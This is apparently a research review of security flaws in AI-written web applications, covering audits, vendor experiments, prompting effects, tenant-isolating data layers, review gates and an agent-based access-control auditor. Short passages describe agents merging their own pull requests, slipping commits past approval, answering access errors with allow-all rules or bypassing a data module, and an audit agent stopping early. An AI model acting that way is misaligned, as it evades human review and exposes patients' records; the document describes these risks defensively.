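The audit covers open-source applications that AI wrote almost entirely. In the full collection of 9,041, the median time between the first and last commit was about eight days. That left little time for a security review, and many of the owners may not have known how to do one. A company that makes clinic software normally has developers who read the changes, tests that run before each release, and customers who ask about security.

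Review should lower the number of flaws, but a commercial product can also be much larger and more complex. The median application in the collection had 8,254 lines of code, whereas an established SaaS product can easily have hundreds of thousands, with far more endpoints and more complicated access rules. Even with a much lower error rate, it could have more flaws in total. The 91% is therefore a good estimate for live, open-source, vibe-coded web applications, but there is no sound way to convert it into a figure for the clinic company.

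The sample is also limited to projects with traces of Claude Code or Lovable. Deng and colleagues analysed the two groups separately and found similarly high rates in both, so the result does not depend on one product. Newer models might do better, since these applications were built before the audit began.

### Experiments by security firms

Three security firms have had agents build whole applications under more controlled conditions. DryRun Security, which sells an AI code reviewer, published its results in March 2026, and Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes them in detail. Tenzai, whose product attacks websites to find flaws, summarised its experiment for a talk at AppSec Day Israel (2026). SecurityWeek's *Vibe-Coded Apps Riddled With Exploitable Security Flaws* covers the third experiment, by Xint, which also sells automated attack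 testing for software.

| | DryRun | Tenzai | Xint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | Claude Code, Codex and Gemini | Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit and Devin | Models from several vendors |
| Applications | Two per agent, six in total | Three per agent, 15 in total | Several small new ones and one large existing one |
| How the firm found flaws | Its own AI reviewer | Three static analysers and two attacking agents, one of them its own, with people verifying every finding | Its own attack product, for 30 minutes per application |
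| Result | 26 of 30 pull requests had a flaw | 70 flaws | 434 flaws |

Each firm used its own product to find at least some of the flaws, and each benefits if customers worry about AI-written code. This gives more reason to doubt the headline numbers than the individual flaws. Tenzai's count is the easiest to trust because humans verified it. Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* also states that every finding was validated and proven exploitable, on a page that promotes the product and offers the report for download.

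DryRun's other headline figure, 143 security issues, probably counts many flaws more than once. It comes from 38 scans of 30 pull requests and the codebases they belonged to. The eight extra scans appear to be two of the starting code and six of the finished applications, which would have reported any remaining flaws again. The six finished applications had 53 issues in total. One of the two projects, a web application for tracking children's allergies and family contacts, had nine issues before the agents began and ended with 13 in Claude's version, 11 in Gemini's and eight in Codex's. The other, a racing game, started with none and ended with eight, seven and six respectively.

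Tenzai's conference summary gives a total of 70 flaws, while SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* reports 69. Either way, the average is just under five per application. This is close to the 5.93 in the audit of live websites, although the applications and methods differed.

### Access rules did worse than injection

All three firms found problems with authorization. In DryRun's test, every agent produced broken access control in both applications, most often an endpoint that let someone delete or change data without logging in. Claude's version of the game lacked an ownership check in its second pull request, and the check was still missing at the end.

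Tenzai's agents handled simple access rules reasonably well but struggled with more complex ones, even though the prompts gave clear and detailed guidance on authorization. In the clinic product, an agent might correctly restrict staff to their own clinic's records but fail to enforce a rule that physiotherapists can read notes only for current patients and managers only while handling a complaint.

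Tenzai found no exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting. AppSec Day Israel's summary of the talk attributes this to the agents consistently using built-in protections that send user input to the database separately from the query, and frontend frameworks that stop users' text from running as code. Xint also found very little injection. It had expected many injection and ownership flaws but found far fewer of both, a result that is somewhat more credible because it goes against the firm's commercial interest. Authorization and ownership flaws were still the second most common type Xint found, with 88 of the 434 flaws, behind 93 that let someone exhaust the server's resources.

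The audit of live websites found injection flaws in 54% of applications, a much worse result than Tenzai's. This may be partly because Tenzai chose the technologies in advance, while the agent or the owner chose them for the vibe-coded websites. OWASP's injection category is also broader than the two types that Tenzai singled out. But these differences may not explain the whole gap, and it would be premature to regard injection as solved.

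The agents did badly when safety depended on something the prompt did not mention. Tenzai designed one task to test this by asking for a feature that required the server to fetch a web address. All five agents let users make the server send requests to any address, which can give an outsider a way into a company's internal systems. In the shop, four of the five let a customer order a negative quantity, and Digital Today names Codex as the exception. Three of the five also let someone create a product with a negative price.

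The applications also lacked general defences. Tenzai found that agents almost never tried to limit repeated login attempts. Without such a limit, a receptionist's password is easier to guess. In DryRun's test, the agents wrote code for limiting requests, but none of them connected it to the application. Similarly, in the game, they checked who was calling on the ordinary endpoints but not on the WebSocket connection, a channel that stays open for live updates.

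### Ownership flaws in a larger application

Ownership flaws made up 11% of the 196 flaws in Xint's small new applications (about 22) and 28% of the 238 flaws in the single large application (about 67). Xint concluded that detailed access rules work in small applications but fail as the application grows.

To show that agents become less reliable as an application grows, Xint would need the number of flaws per endpoint. Its figures support a weaker conclusion, because the share of ownership flaws would rise in a larger application even if the agent forgot the ownership check equally often on each endpoint. That check can be missing on every endpoint, while some other flaws, such as a default password or a debugging mode left on, tend to occur once per application, whatever its size.

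The large application also had a different history. It was Gnuboard7, an established PHP program that Xint moved to newer frameworks and then asked AI to make more secure. Xint did this so that the flaws would reflect the limits of AI rather than the quirks of old code, but some may still have come from the original design or the move. With only one application of this kind, nobody can separate the effect of its size from that of its history.

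The result still matters for SaaS companies because, whatever the cause, ownership flaws were a much bigger part of the problem in the application that most resembled an established product.

### Scanner findings in developers' own projects

The experiments so far used either finished websites or tasks that a security firm had invented. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) instead collected sessions in which developers used agents for their own projects. The developers had installed Entire, a tool that records these sessions and marks whether a person or an agent wrote each committed line. The dataset first appeared in April 2026 and had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories by September.

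The researchers ran Semgrep, a static analyser, on each project before and after every commit and counted the findings that appeared or disappeared in the files the commit changed. The table gives the rates per 1,000 added lines, and the last column is the difference between the first two.

| Who wrote the committed code | New findings | Findings removed | Net increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
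| People and agents together | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Agents, at least 99% of it | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

Vibe-coded commits introduced findings at about 3.8 times the human-only rate. When people and agents both contributed code, the rate was only slightly above the human-only rate, and the net increase was about the same. However, the developers chose how to work and may have written the sensitive parts themselves, so these results don't show that an agent is safe as long as a person stays involved.

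The ratio is a poor guide to the risk for personal data. One rule accounts for 33% of all the new findings. It flags files that tell GitHub how to build and test a project if they refer to an outside component by a label that the component's owner can later attach to different code. This is a real risk, but it is unrelated to whether a receptionist can open another clinic's invoice. A second rule, about building file paths in JavaScript, accounts for another 13%.

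Such a count would catch few missing ownership checks. Khan saw the same limitation in AI-written backends, where static analysers mainly reported configuration problems and manual attacks found the logic flaws. The ratio of 3.8 therefore can't show whether agents are far worse than people at access control or no worse at all.

The ratio does not adjust for other differences between the groups, which could also have produced it. Vibe-coded projects may be newer, and setting up a new project requires writing build files, where a third of the findings occur. Developers who let an agent write everything may be less experienced, or may care less about a weekend project. The participants were early adopters who agreed to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions came from Entire's own repository.

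Vibe coding makes up 41% of the sessions, yet the overall rate of new findings is 0.13, barely above the human-only rate. If this is an average over all the added lines, vibe-coded commits contain at most about 6% of those lines, so the other commits must be much larger. Some may include copied libraries or data files, which add thousands of lines but few findings and would make people's own code look safer than it is.

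### Whether people do better on the same work

People also often make access-control mistakes, so high rates of insecure applications don't show that agents are worse than people. Yang and colleagues found unreported access flaws in 77% of the popular open-source projects they searched, compared with the 64% of vibe-coded applications that had broken access control. The projects and search methods were too different for this to show that vibe-coded applications are safer.

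Deng and colleagues also cite a much lower figure for ordinary software, from OWASP, which reports that 3.74% of tested applications had broken access control. They warn against comparing this directly with their own figure, because the two figures come from very different ways of looking for flaws.

Comparing people and agents is fairer when they work on similar tasks. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared pull requests by five agents with pull requests by people, all from public GitHub repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. A program searched the added lines of 8,933 pull requests for patterns associated with eight types of flaw. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the people's. Agents were less likely to write passwords or keys directly into the code (0.9% against 2.2%).

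The rate varied widely between agents. It was 1.6% for Cursor and 2.5% for Codex, but 9.5% for Claude Code, about twice the human rate. Claude Code's figure comes from only 241 pull requests. Its pull requests were also much larger than people's, with a median of 495 changed lines compared with 52, so each had more code that could contain a suspicious pattern.

This is the best result for AI in the field data, but it has serious limits. Developers choose which tasks to give an agent and may keep the difficult ones for themselves. All the human pull requests came from 810 repositories where agents had also been active, while about 70% of the agents' pull requests came from other repositories. The pattern search, like Semgrep, can hardly detect missing ownership checks. The agents are also well over a year old.

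Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, matched the tasks more closely and got a less favourable result for AI code. They took 787,562 functions that people had written in open-source projects and had models write their own version of each from the short description in its code. In Python and Java, a static analyser found more security problems in the AI versions, and more severe ones. In C, the AI versions had fewer high-severity memory errors than the human ones. The Python and Java result is more relevant to SaaS because those languages are common on web servers.

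However, the models had only the description to work from. The people who wrote the original functions knew the rest of the program, and some of their code had been corrected over many years. Most of the models were also old. The researchers later tried a newer one, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks from a benchmark they had built, and the analyser reported security problems in about a third of its answers. They had chosen functions that were especially prone to problems for this benchmark, so a third is not a typical rate.

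Some comparisons don't measure error rates. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found that people had introduced more than 75% of the vulnerabilities in its sample. That share can make AI look safer than it is, because it would be a good result if AI had written half the code but a very bad one if AI had written 5%. The SusVibes benchmark has the opposite bias because Zhao and colleagues built it from tasks on which human developers had already made a security mistake.

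Kraishan cites two earlier experiments on programmers who used AI assistants, which reached partly conflicting conclusions. In both, a person wrote the program with AI help, so the experiments can't show how an agent working largely alone compares with a developer.

### The missing measurement

Nobody seems to have given the same SaaS features to professional developers and current agents, then attacked both versions using accounts from two tenants. It is therefore unknown whether agents omit ownership checks more or less often than the developers they replace. It is also unknown how many missing checks remain after a company's usual review, because most commercial code is private and companies have little reason to publish their mistakes.

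A test comparing agents with developers would have to be large, because both may leave out the access check on only a few endpoints. Suppose developers left it out on 1% of endpoints and agents on 2%. Researchers would need about 2,300 endpoints from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. That is more than ten products per group with 220 endpoints each, and the number needed would be higher because flaws tend to cluster. Someone would also have to write down who may see each record before testing either group's code.

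## What reduces these errors before the code is written

A company can give its agent better instructions, or organise its code so that a forgotten instruction does less harm. Instructions take almost no effort to write, but they only make mistakes rarer.

### Reminders, requirement lists and access policies

Suppose the clinic company asks an agent to let patients download their invoices. The simplest security instruction the company can add is a general reminder, such as "follow security best practices". This reminder can prompt the agent to use knowledge it already has, for example that passwords need hashing.

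In a requirement list, the developer names particular protections. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, used a fixed paragraph to ask for protections including safe database queries, secure cookies and access control that lets users act "only on their own resources". The agent can learn from this paragraph that ownership matters, but not whether an invoice belongs to the patient, the clinic or both.

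An access policy for each record type answers that question. The clinic's policy might begin like this, with every permission limited to the user's own clinic and anything unlisted refused:

| Record | Patient | Receptionist | Physiotherapist | Practice manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | Read own | Read, create | None | Read, create, refund, export |
| Appointment | Read, book and cancel own | Read, change | Read and change own | Read, change |
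| Clinical note | Read own | None | Read and write for current patients | Read while handling that patient's complaint |
| Staff account | None | Change own phone number | Change own phone number | Create, remove, change roles |

Writing the table forces the company to make decisions that an agent would otherwise make by accident, such as whether a parent may read a teenager's invoices.

The policy can still be wrong. According to *Reparo* (2026), a paper on generating and checking access policies, developers' policies are often incomplete, outdated or incorrect. *Reparo* checks a policy against concrete requests, each with an expected decision. The clinic company could add similar examples to its table. For instance, the software should refuse a patient who requests the invoice of another patient at the same clinic, and a receptionist who tries to issue a refund.

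Such rules usually go in the instruction file that an agent reads at the start of a task. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a survey of 2,303 instruction files in which only 14.8% had any security-related content.

A written policy also doesn't guarantee that the code follows it. In Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's experiment, a model dropped ownership conditions that were in the sentence it was translating. *Constitutional Spec-Driven Development* (2026) proposes linking each security rule to the lines of code that implement it, which would at least show reviewers which code to check. There seems to be no published test of how much writing a policy for each record type improves an agent's code.

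### How much a reminder helps

There is better evidence for general reminders. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave agents 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The agents had to rebuild a function, a file or a larger part of a project from a description that didn't mention security. The researchers then repeated the tasks with four models, adding one sentence that asked for code that was secure and "free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

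| Model | Works and is secure, no reminder | Works and is secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

A one-sentence reminder was very effective for three of the models, and it barely changed how many programs worked. But even with the reminder, nearly half of GPT-5.6 Sol's working programs were vulnerable.

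The reminder helped least where the code had to withhold something. Without it, six models made 144 attempts at tasks in which the flaw exposed information, and only one attempt both worked and was secure. With the reminder, results on these tasks stayed near the bottom. Wu and colleagues attribute this to policies that the agent can't see. In the clinic product, a reminder is therefore more likely to prevent a pasted-together query than to stop an endpoint from returning clinical notes to a receptionist.

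Andročec tested the longer paragraph on complete applications. Claude Code and Codex each built 100 web applications from fixed specifications, once with the paragraph and once without it, for a total of 400. With the paragraph, the average number of scanner findings per application fell from 20.1 to 13.5, and high-severity findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54.

Most of the improvement was in configuration, such as security headers and cookie settings. The scanners are poor at detecting missing ownership checks, so the result doesn't show whether the agents followed the instruction about users' own resources. Andročec also expects the paragraph to help less when an agent edits an existing product, because somebody has already chosen most of the settings.

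As a side effect, the paragraph roughly doubled the average number of outside packages that each application declared, from about three to more than six. Agents often added login or session packages to applications that had no users at all. High-severity warnings about packages rose from 198 to 344, largely because of three packages that agents chose to meet the new requirements. Other packages do the same jobs without those warnings, so a company can specify in the instruction which packages to use.

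### Delivering requirements for each task

Much of a long requirement list may be irrelevant to the task. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, a paper from October 2026, tests a tool that selects requirements from a security manual by matching terms in the task description. The author built both the tool and the manual.

The experiment used the 28 *BaxBench* scenarios under three conditions. In the baseline, the prompt contained nothing about security. In the second, the model received the selected requirements. In the third, the prompt listed the weaknesses that the benchmark's attacks target, which a developer could not normally know in advance. The direct-call run used a single answer from Claude Opus 4.5, and the other two runs used Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. The table shows how many working programs withstood the attacks.

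| Run | Baseline | Selected requirements | Tested weaknesses named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call, FastAPI | 17 of 26 (65%) | 18 of 21 (86%) | 23 of 27 (85%) |
| Agent, FastAPI | 16 of 23 (70%) | 15 of 18 (83%) | 20 of 22 (91%) |
| Agent, Flask | 18 of 24 (75%) | 16 of 19 (84%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |

The selected requirements look much more useful in percentages than in counts. In the direct-call run, they produced only one more secure program than the baseline and five fewer working programs. In the agent runs, they produced one or two fewer secure programs than the baseline. Of the three conditions, naming the weaknesses produced the highest number of secure programs in both FastAPI runs but the lowest in the Flask run.

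Some of the failed programs were arguably better than their test results suggest. In the direct-call run, the requirements caused six programs that had worked in the baseline to fail. Four of them failed because they were stricter than the tests expected. For example, one required a password of at least eight characters, while the test used `pass1`. In a rerun of the agents' programs with more realistic test values, the requirements gave 20 secure programs in FastAPI, compared with 17 in the baseline, and 19 in Flask, the same as the baseline. These results are weaker evidence because the new values were chosen after the first results were seen.

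These samples are too small to settle much. The 95% confidence intervals, about 46% to 81% for 17 out of 26 and 65% to 95% for 18 out of 21, overlap widely. The paper estimates that the experiment had only a 14% chance of detecting a gain of 12.5 percentage points in the secure-pass rate. An 80% chance, the usual target, would require roughly 230 independent programs in each condition.

The 12.5-point figure comes from *BaxBench*'s own published results for Claude Opus 4.5, which cover all 392 tasks and are more informative:

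| Prompt | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 86.2% | 56.1% | 65% |
| General reminder | 84.7% | 66.1% | 78% |
| Tested weaknesses named | 80.9% | 68.6% | 85% |

The general reminder raised the secure-pass rate by about four-fifths as much as naming the exact weaknesses did. For flaws that are wrong in any program, a company can therefore get most of the benefit without a long list of weaknesses. It would do better to spend its effort on the access policy, which no general manual contains.

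### Stronger models, hardened agents and better prompts

Deng and colleagues compared several ways of preventing flaws that had occurred in vibe-coded applications. In the replay experiment described earlier, an agent rebuilt the features behind 70 such flaws. The baseline was GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range model, with a short prompt. Each other condition changed one thing from this baseline, and each percentage is based on 210 runs.

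| Condition | Flaw returned | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 25.7% | |
| Prompt asks for code "ready for production" | 11.0% | −14.8 |
| Agent has a set of security-hardening instructions | 11.9% | −13.8 |
| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 22.9% | −2.9 |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% | −1.9 |
| Stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.2% | +0.5 |
| Weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.5% | +13.8 |
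| Prompt gives detailed technical instructions | 45.7% | +20.0 |

Asking for production-ready code more than halved the rate, although the prompt didn't mention the flaw. This is probably because many of the original mistakes came from building something for a demonstration, and "production-ready" implies that real users will depend on the result. The hardened agent did about as well. Asking for good structure or a self-review led to small improvements that could easily be due to chance.

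Moving from the weak model to the mid-range one helped a lot, but moving from there to the strongest didn't help at all. The comparison covers only one family of models, so it doesn't show that model progress has stopped mattering.

The result for detailed prompts suggests that a longer request is not necessarily safer. Deng and colleagues observed that agents followed the technical instructions more literally and used less of their own judgement. The experiment didn't include an access policy, which is a different kind of detail because it states who may see a record and leaves the method to the agent.

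The measures also worked on different mistakes. Asking for production-ready code reduced flaws caused by unstated security rules from 24.2% to 6.1%. Security tasks that someone had postponed and forgotten caused the flaw to return in 28.6% of runs, with or without the hardening instructions. No condition prevented all 70 flaws.

If an agent omitted the ownership check on 1% of endpoints and the best prompt reduced that rate by the same proportion, it would fall to about 0.43%. Assuming mistakes are independent, a product with 220 endpoints would still have a 61% chance of at least one missing check, down from 89%.

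### A data layer that adds the clinic number

To do much better, the company has to stop relying on the agent to remember the check on every endpoint. It can put all access to clinic records in one small module:

```python
class ClinicData:
    def __init__(self, user):
        self._clinic_id = user.clinic_id

    def get(self, table, record_id):
        if table not in CLINIC_TABLES:
            raise PermissionError(table)
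        return _db.fetch_one(
            f"SELECT * FROM {table} "
            "WHERE id = ? AND clinic_id = ?",
            [record_id, self._clinic_id])
```

An endpoint fetches an invoice with `ClinicData(current_user).get("invoices", invoice_id)`. The module takes the clinic number from the verified session, and the caller cannot supply a different one. If the receptionist at clinic 7 requests invoice 1043, which belongs to another clinic, the module finds nothing. Endpoints can no longer run the original flawed query, `SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = ?`, because the module doesn't accept SQL from them.

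In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) describe such a layer in a commercial hotel-management system. They built it for AI agents that look up bookings while the product is running, but it constrains code written by coding agents in the same way. Its query function accepts only a query object from an approved builder, which always adds the tenant condition. If a developer passes it ordinary SQL text, the program stops with an error, so someone will notice if the condition was forgotten.

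The layer has to add the condition to every table in a query. Baig and colleagues found that, for one link between tables in the hotel system, 15.72% of rows pointed to another tenant's record, because hotels shared a register of guests. A query that checked only the first table would have returned the names and contact details of other hotels' guests.

Patient accounts need a version of the clinic's module that also adds `patient_id` from the session. Finer rules, such as which physiotherapist may read a note, still need separate checks.

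An agent can bypass the module by opening its own database connection, for instance because a monthly report needs a query that the module doesn't support. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that any code that bypasses their query builder can read every tenant's data, since the database account has no restrictions. The company can reduce this risk by keeping the database password out of reach of endpoint code and rejecting changes that import the database library outside the module.

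The layer also slows queries. In the hotel system, a query across three tenants took about 452 milliseconds through the builder, compared with 65 for a query with only a tenant condition. But 346 of the extra 387 milliseconds came from a filter that excludes deleted records and lacked a suitable index. For users with access to 15 or more hotels, the same query took about ten seconds. A company that copies the design should test it with its largest customers.

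### Database rules as a second barrier

If an agent's code bypasses the module, row-level security can still keep the flawed invoice query from returning another clinic's rows. This requires the server to identify the clinic to the database on each request and to connect through an account that is subject to row-level security's policies. In Postgres, administrators and a table's owner normally bypass these policies, so a server that connects as the owner gets no protection.

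Reused database connections can also expose one clinic's records to another. Opening a connection is slow, so servers usually keep a pool of open ones and reuse them across requests. If one request sets a connection's clinic number to 7 and the next, from a receptionist at clinic 12, fails to replace it, the receptionist gets clinic 7's records even though every query is correct. Baig and colleagues avoid this by opening a new connection for each request, which took about 638 milliseconds over their remote network link. In Postgres, a server can instead set the clinic number for a single transaction, after which the database discards it.

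Restricted views can offer similar protection in databases without row-level security. Baig and colleagues let the application's account read only these views, not the underlying tables, so a query that named a table directly failed with an error. They tested this on a local copy but had not installed it on the live system, where database changes required formal approval.

### Endpoints that refuse by default

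The tenant condition doesn't determine which roles may use a function. In many frameworks, an endpoint is open unless the developer adds a check, which is how the clinic's invoice export could end up public. The company can reverse this with a function that runs before every request:

```python
@app.before_request
def check_access():
    rule = ACCESS_RULES.get(request.endpoint)
    if rule is None or not rule(current_user):
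        abort(403)
```

`ACCESS_RULES` lists, in one file, who may call each endpoint. If an agent adds `/api/invoices/export` without a rule, the server refuses every request to it, and an accountant soon reports that the export doesn't work. The login page needs a rule that admits everyone, and somebody has to write it deliberately.

A policy needs an explicit default refusal. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy point out that a Rego policy without one returns "undefined" for a request that no rule covers. The outcome then depends on the calling program, and some programs may allow the request.

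An agent can defeat this measure by responding to the error with a rule that allows everyone. The function also protects only requests that pass through it, so it doesn't protect a separate file store with public links or a live-update channel that another program handles.

### Responses that list the permitted fields

A correct role and clinic still don't stop the server from sending too much. For each kind of user, the company can define a response format:

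```python
class InvoiceForPatient(BaseModel):
    number: int
    issued: date
    treatment: str
    balance: Decimal
```

Before sending every invoice, the server removes any column that isn't on a list of allowed columns. If a developer later adds a column for internal comments, patients won't receive it. A similar list for incoming data stops a user from changing `clinic_id` along with their phone number.

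The format can't check the contents of a permitted field, so if a receptionist types a diagnosis into `treatment`, the server will send it. It also doesn't affect logs or data the server sends to an email provider, unless those pass through their own lists. Baig and colleagues mask contact details at the single point through which all results leave their tools, so a new tool's results are masked automatically too. They deliberately provided no setting to turn this off.

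### Which changes an agent may make alone

These measures gather the sensitive decisions into a few files, which makes it practical for a person to approve changes to them. A reasonable division for the clinic company would be:

| Change | Who approves it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Layout, wording and styling | The agent may merge it after automatic checks | The server has already limited the data |
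| Faster or tidier code that uses the existing data layer, without a new cache | The agent may merge it after automatic checks | The access rules stay the same |
| A new or changed access rule | A named developer who knows the policy | One line can open an endpoint to everyone |
| The data layer, database policies and permissions | A named developer, with a second reviewer | One mistake can expose every clinic |
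| A new field in a response, log or cache | A named developer | The feature works just as well with too much data |
| A new outside recipient, such as an analytics provider | The person responsible for privacy | The clinics may have to authorize it |
| Deletion or conversion of live records | A named developer | The company may be unable to undo it |

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues for a similar split, in which agents review most changes and people approve high-risk ones, new architecture and regulated code for which somebody must bear legal responsibility. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026), a study of agents' pull requests, also recommends human approval for high-risk changes and suggests the number of changed files or lines as one way to select them. However, size is a bad guide to access flaws, because an agent can expose every invoice by deleting one line, and a new colour scheme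 may affect 50 files.

An agent can ignore a sentence in an instruction file that forbids it to edit `ACCESS_RULES`, so the company needs a control in the code-hosting service that blocks the merge. According to *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), GitHub can require approval from someone other than the person who submitted the latest change, and it can cancel an approval when the code changes afterwards, but both settings are off by default. With both off, an agent could add a commit to an approved pull request and merge code that nobody had read.

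Agents differ in their built-in restrictions. GitHub's Copilot agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request. On some subscriptions, Claude Code has a check that blocks similar actions, but the company would need it most when the agent runs unattended, and the check is off then.

Many pull requests don't get independent approval. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that 77.5% of agents' merged pull requests were merged by the account that submitted them, compared with 57.6% of people's. *Who Approved This?* (2026), which examines approvals at a financial technology startup, cites a study in which most AI-generated pull requests received no human review. It also reports that Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly every internal pull request but don't approve any. If an agent works through a developer's account, the record may not show whether a person gave the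 approval, so the agent should have its own account.

*Collaborator or Assistant?* found that Copilot's pull requests spent a median of three hours in review and that about 22% of reviews led to a revision. If the clinic company merged 100 agent changes a week and reviewed them all, its developers would have a strong incentive to skim. If only the ten that touched the sensitive files needed approval, a developer could compare each one with the access policy.

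A clinic owner who builds the product alone with an AI application builder has no colleague to give this approval. Deng and colleagues advise treating such applications as prototypes and not casually exposing them to real users. The owner could develop the product with invented patient records and pay a developer to check the access rules before entering real ones.

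## What review, scanners and tests catch

Good instructions and a shared data layer make missing access checks rarer, but some will still get into the code. At the clinic company, an automatic scan, a human reviewer or a set of tests might catch them. The flaw in the PDF endpoint described earlier is hard for all three to catch, because the endpoint does check that an invoice belongs to the caller's clinic, but not that it belongs to the patient requesting it.

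### Static analysers

Static analysers such as GitHub's CodeQL are suited to finding injection flaws, which follow the same pattern in every product. They also have some authorization rules, but Duarte and colleagues explain that these only check whether an endpoint has one of its framework's usual guards. The PDF endpoint has `@login_required`, so it would pass.

An analyser could instead flag every query that uses an ID from the request to fetch a record. But the ownership check may be in another file, so the analyser would flag secure endpoints as well as the faulty one.

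Scanner results need checking even for injection flaws. On a standard set of Java test cases, CodeQL caught nearly every injection flaw but also flagged 51% of the safe cases. It did much worse on the Python set. In *Broken by Default* (2026), CodeQL found none of 90 flaws that a mathematical solver had proved, but the models that wrote the code identified 70 of the 89 they reviewed.

Static analysers are still worth running on every change because they take few resources and produce consistent results. They can even help with access control by enforcing the rule that only the data layer may open a database connection.

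### Sending an agent to every endpoint

A language model can read the invoice code and infer that invoices are private, which a fixed rule can't do. Duarte and colleagues built a tool, ABSENTIA, that makes a model do this systematically. It reads the source code without running the application, and works in four stages:

1. An agent identifies the framework, the database library and the login system, and works out how the application decides who may see which records.
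2. Two agents separately find the expressions that this application uses to declare endpoints, read input, query the database and identify the caller. An ordinary program searches for these expressions and builds a map that links each endpoint to its code.
3. For each endpoint, an agent reads the code and lists what the endpoint should guarantee, such as "only the patient named on an invoice can download it". It looks for the code that enforces each guarantee, then tries to describe a request that the server would accept and the guarantee forbids. If it succeeds, it reports the request and the relevant lines.
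4. Another agent looks for harmful combinations, such as one endpoint that stores a file under any name and another that serves files from the same place.

The researchers tested the tool on 30 published access flaws from 25 open-source applications. They compared it with two static analysers and with an agent that used the same model but had only a general instruction to audit the code.

| Tool | Flaws found, out of 30 | Average reports per run | Reports confirmed |
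|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 0 | Not given | Not measured |
| Semgrep | 0 | 213 | Not measured |
| Undirected agent | 3 | 6 | 74% |
| Agent sent to each endpoint | 18 | 119 | 41% |
| ABSENTIA, with guarantees and forbidden requests | 19 | 77 | 51% |

The undirected agent mostly failed because it stopped too soon. It could take 200 turns but used 59 on average, and in 24 of the 30 runs it ended by declaring the audit finished. Nearly all of the improvement came from sending the same model to every endpoint. Requiring it to describe a forbidden request uncovered only one more flaw but cut the number of reports by a third.

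ABSENTIA found 19 of the 30 flaws, or 63%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 78%. In two of the 19 cases, it also reported the flaw in the corrected version, so it had not identified what was wrong. Three of the 11 flaws it missed were on endpoints missing from the map. In the other eight cases, an agent read the right code but didn't report the flaw. Results also varied between runs. On eight smaller applications, each run found 68% of the flaws on average, but only 50% were found in all five runs.

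The tool infers the access policy from the code, so it probably works best when most of the code is right. If no endpoint at the clinic company distinguished between patients, an agent would have little evidence that the PDF endpoint should do so.

### What 51% means for someone with 40 findings

Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, produced the 51% figure by judging a random sample of the reports against the code. A security researcher on the team then judged some of the same reports without seeing the model's answers, and confirmed 42% of those from ABSENTIA.

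A reviewer with 40 findings should therefore expect about 17 to 20 real flaws and 20 to 23 false alarms. If each finding takes 15 minutes to check, the whole list takes ten hours, or roughly half an hour for each real flaw. That is a good use of time for a product that holds medical records. Starting with the highest-confidence findings won't save time, because ABSENTIA gives most findings its highest confidence rating. But each finding describes a request, so the reviewer can check it by sending that request to a test copy of the product.

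Working through the list doesn't make the product safe. If ABSENTIA finds 63% of access flaws and the list contains 20 real ones, it has missed about 12 more. The estimate is rough because published flaws may be easier or harder to find than others.

The median run cost $44, or about $0.20 per endpoint. After a change, the tool can reuse its conclusions for endpoints whose code is unaffected, which saved a median of 37% of the work. The audit used an open-weight model, so a company could run it on its own machines without sending its code to anyone.

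### How closely people read agents' changes

Many changes by agents get no visible human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and only 16% had one from a person. Someone may have read some of the others before merging them but left no comment.

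In projects that allowed a comparison, people had reviewed 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of those by humans, which suggests that they don't neglect agents' work in particular. But about a quarter of their comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix an error, compared with under 2% of their comments on human changes.

Reviewers also seem to become less demanding as they get used to agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in 2025. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last tenth, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The pull requests didn't get smaller, and the approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period.

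The agents may have improved during those months, which would make more approvals reasonable, and the researchers had no measure of code quality to rule this out. They consider habit the better explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to comment less. Trusting the agents with access checks is risky even if their record is good, because one faulty endpoint can be enough to expose personal data.

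Reviewers say they are more careful with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving an AI-written change. If they still had doubts, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

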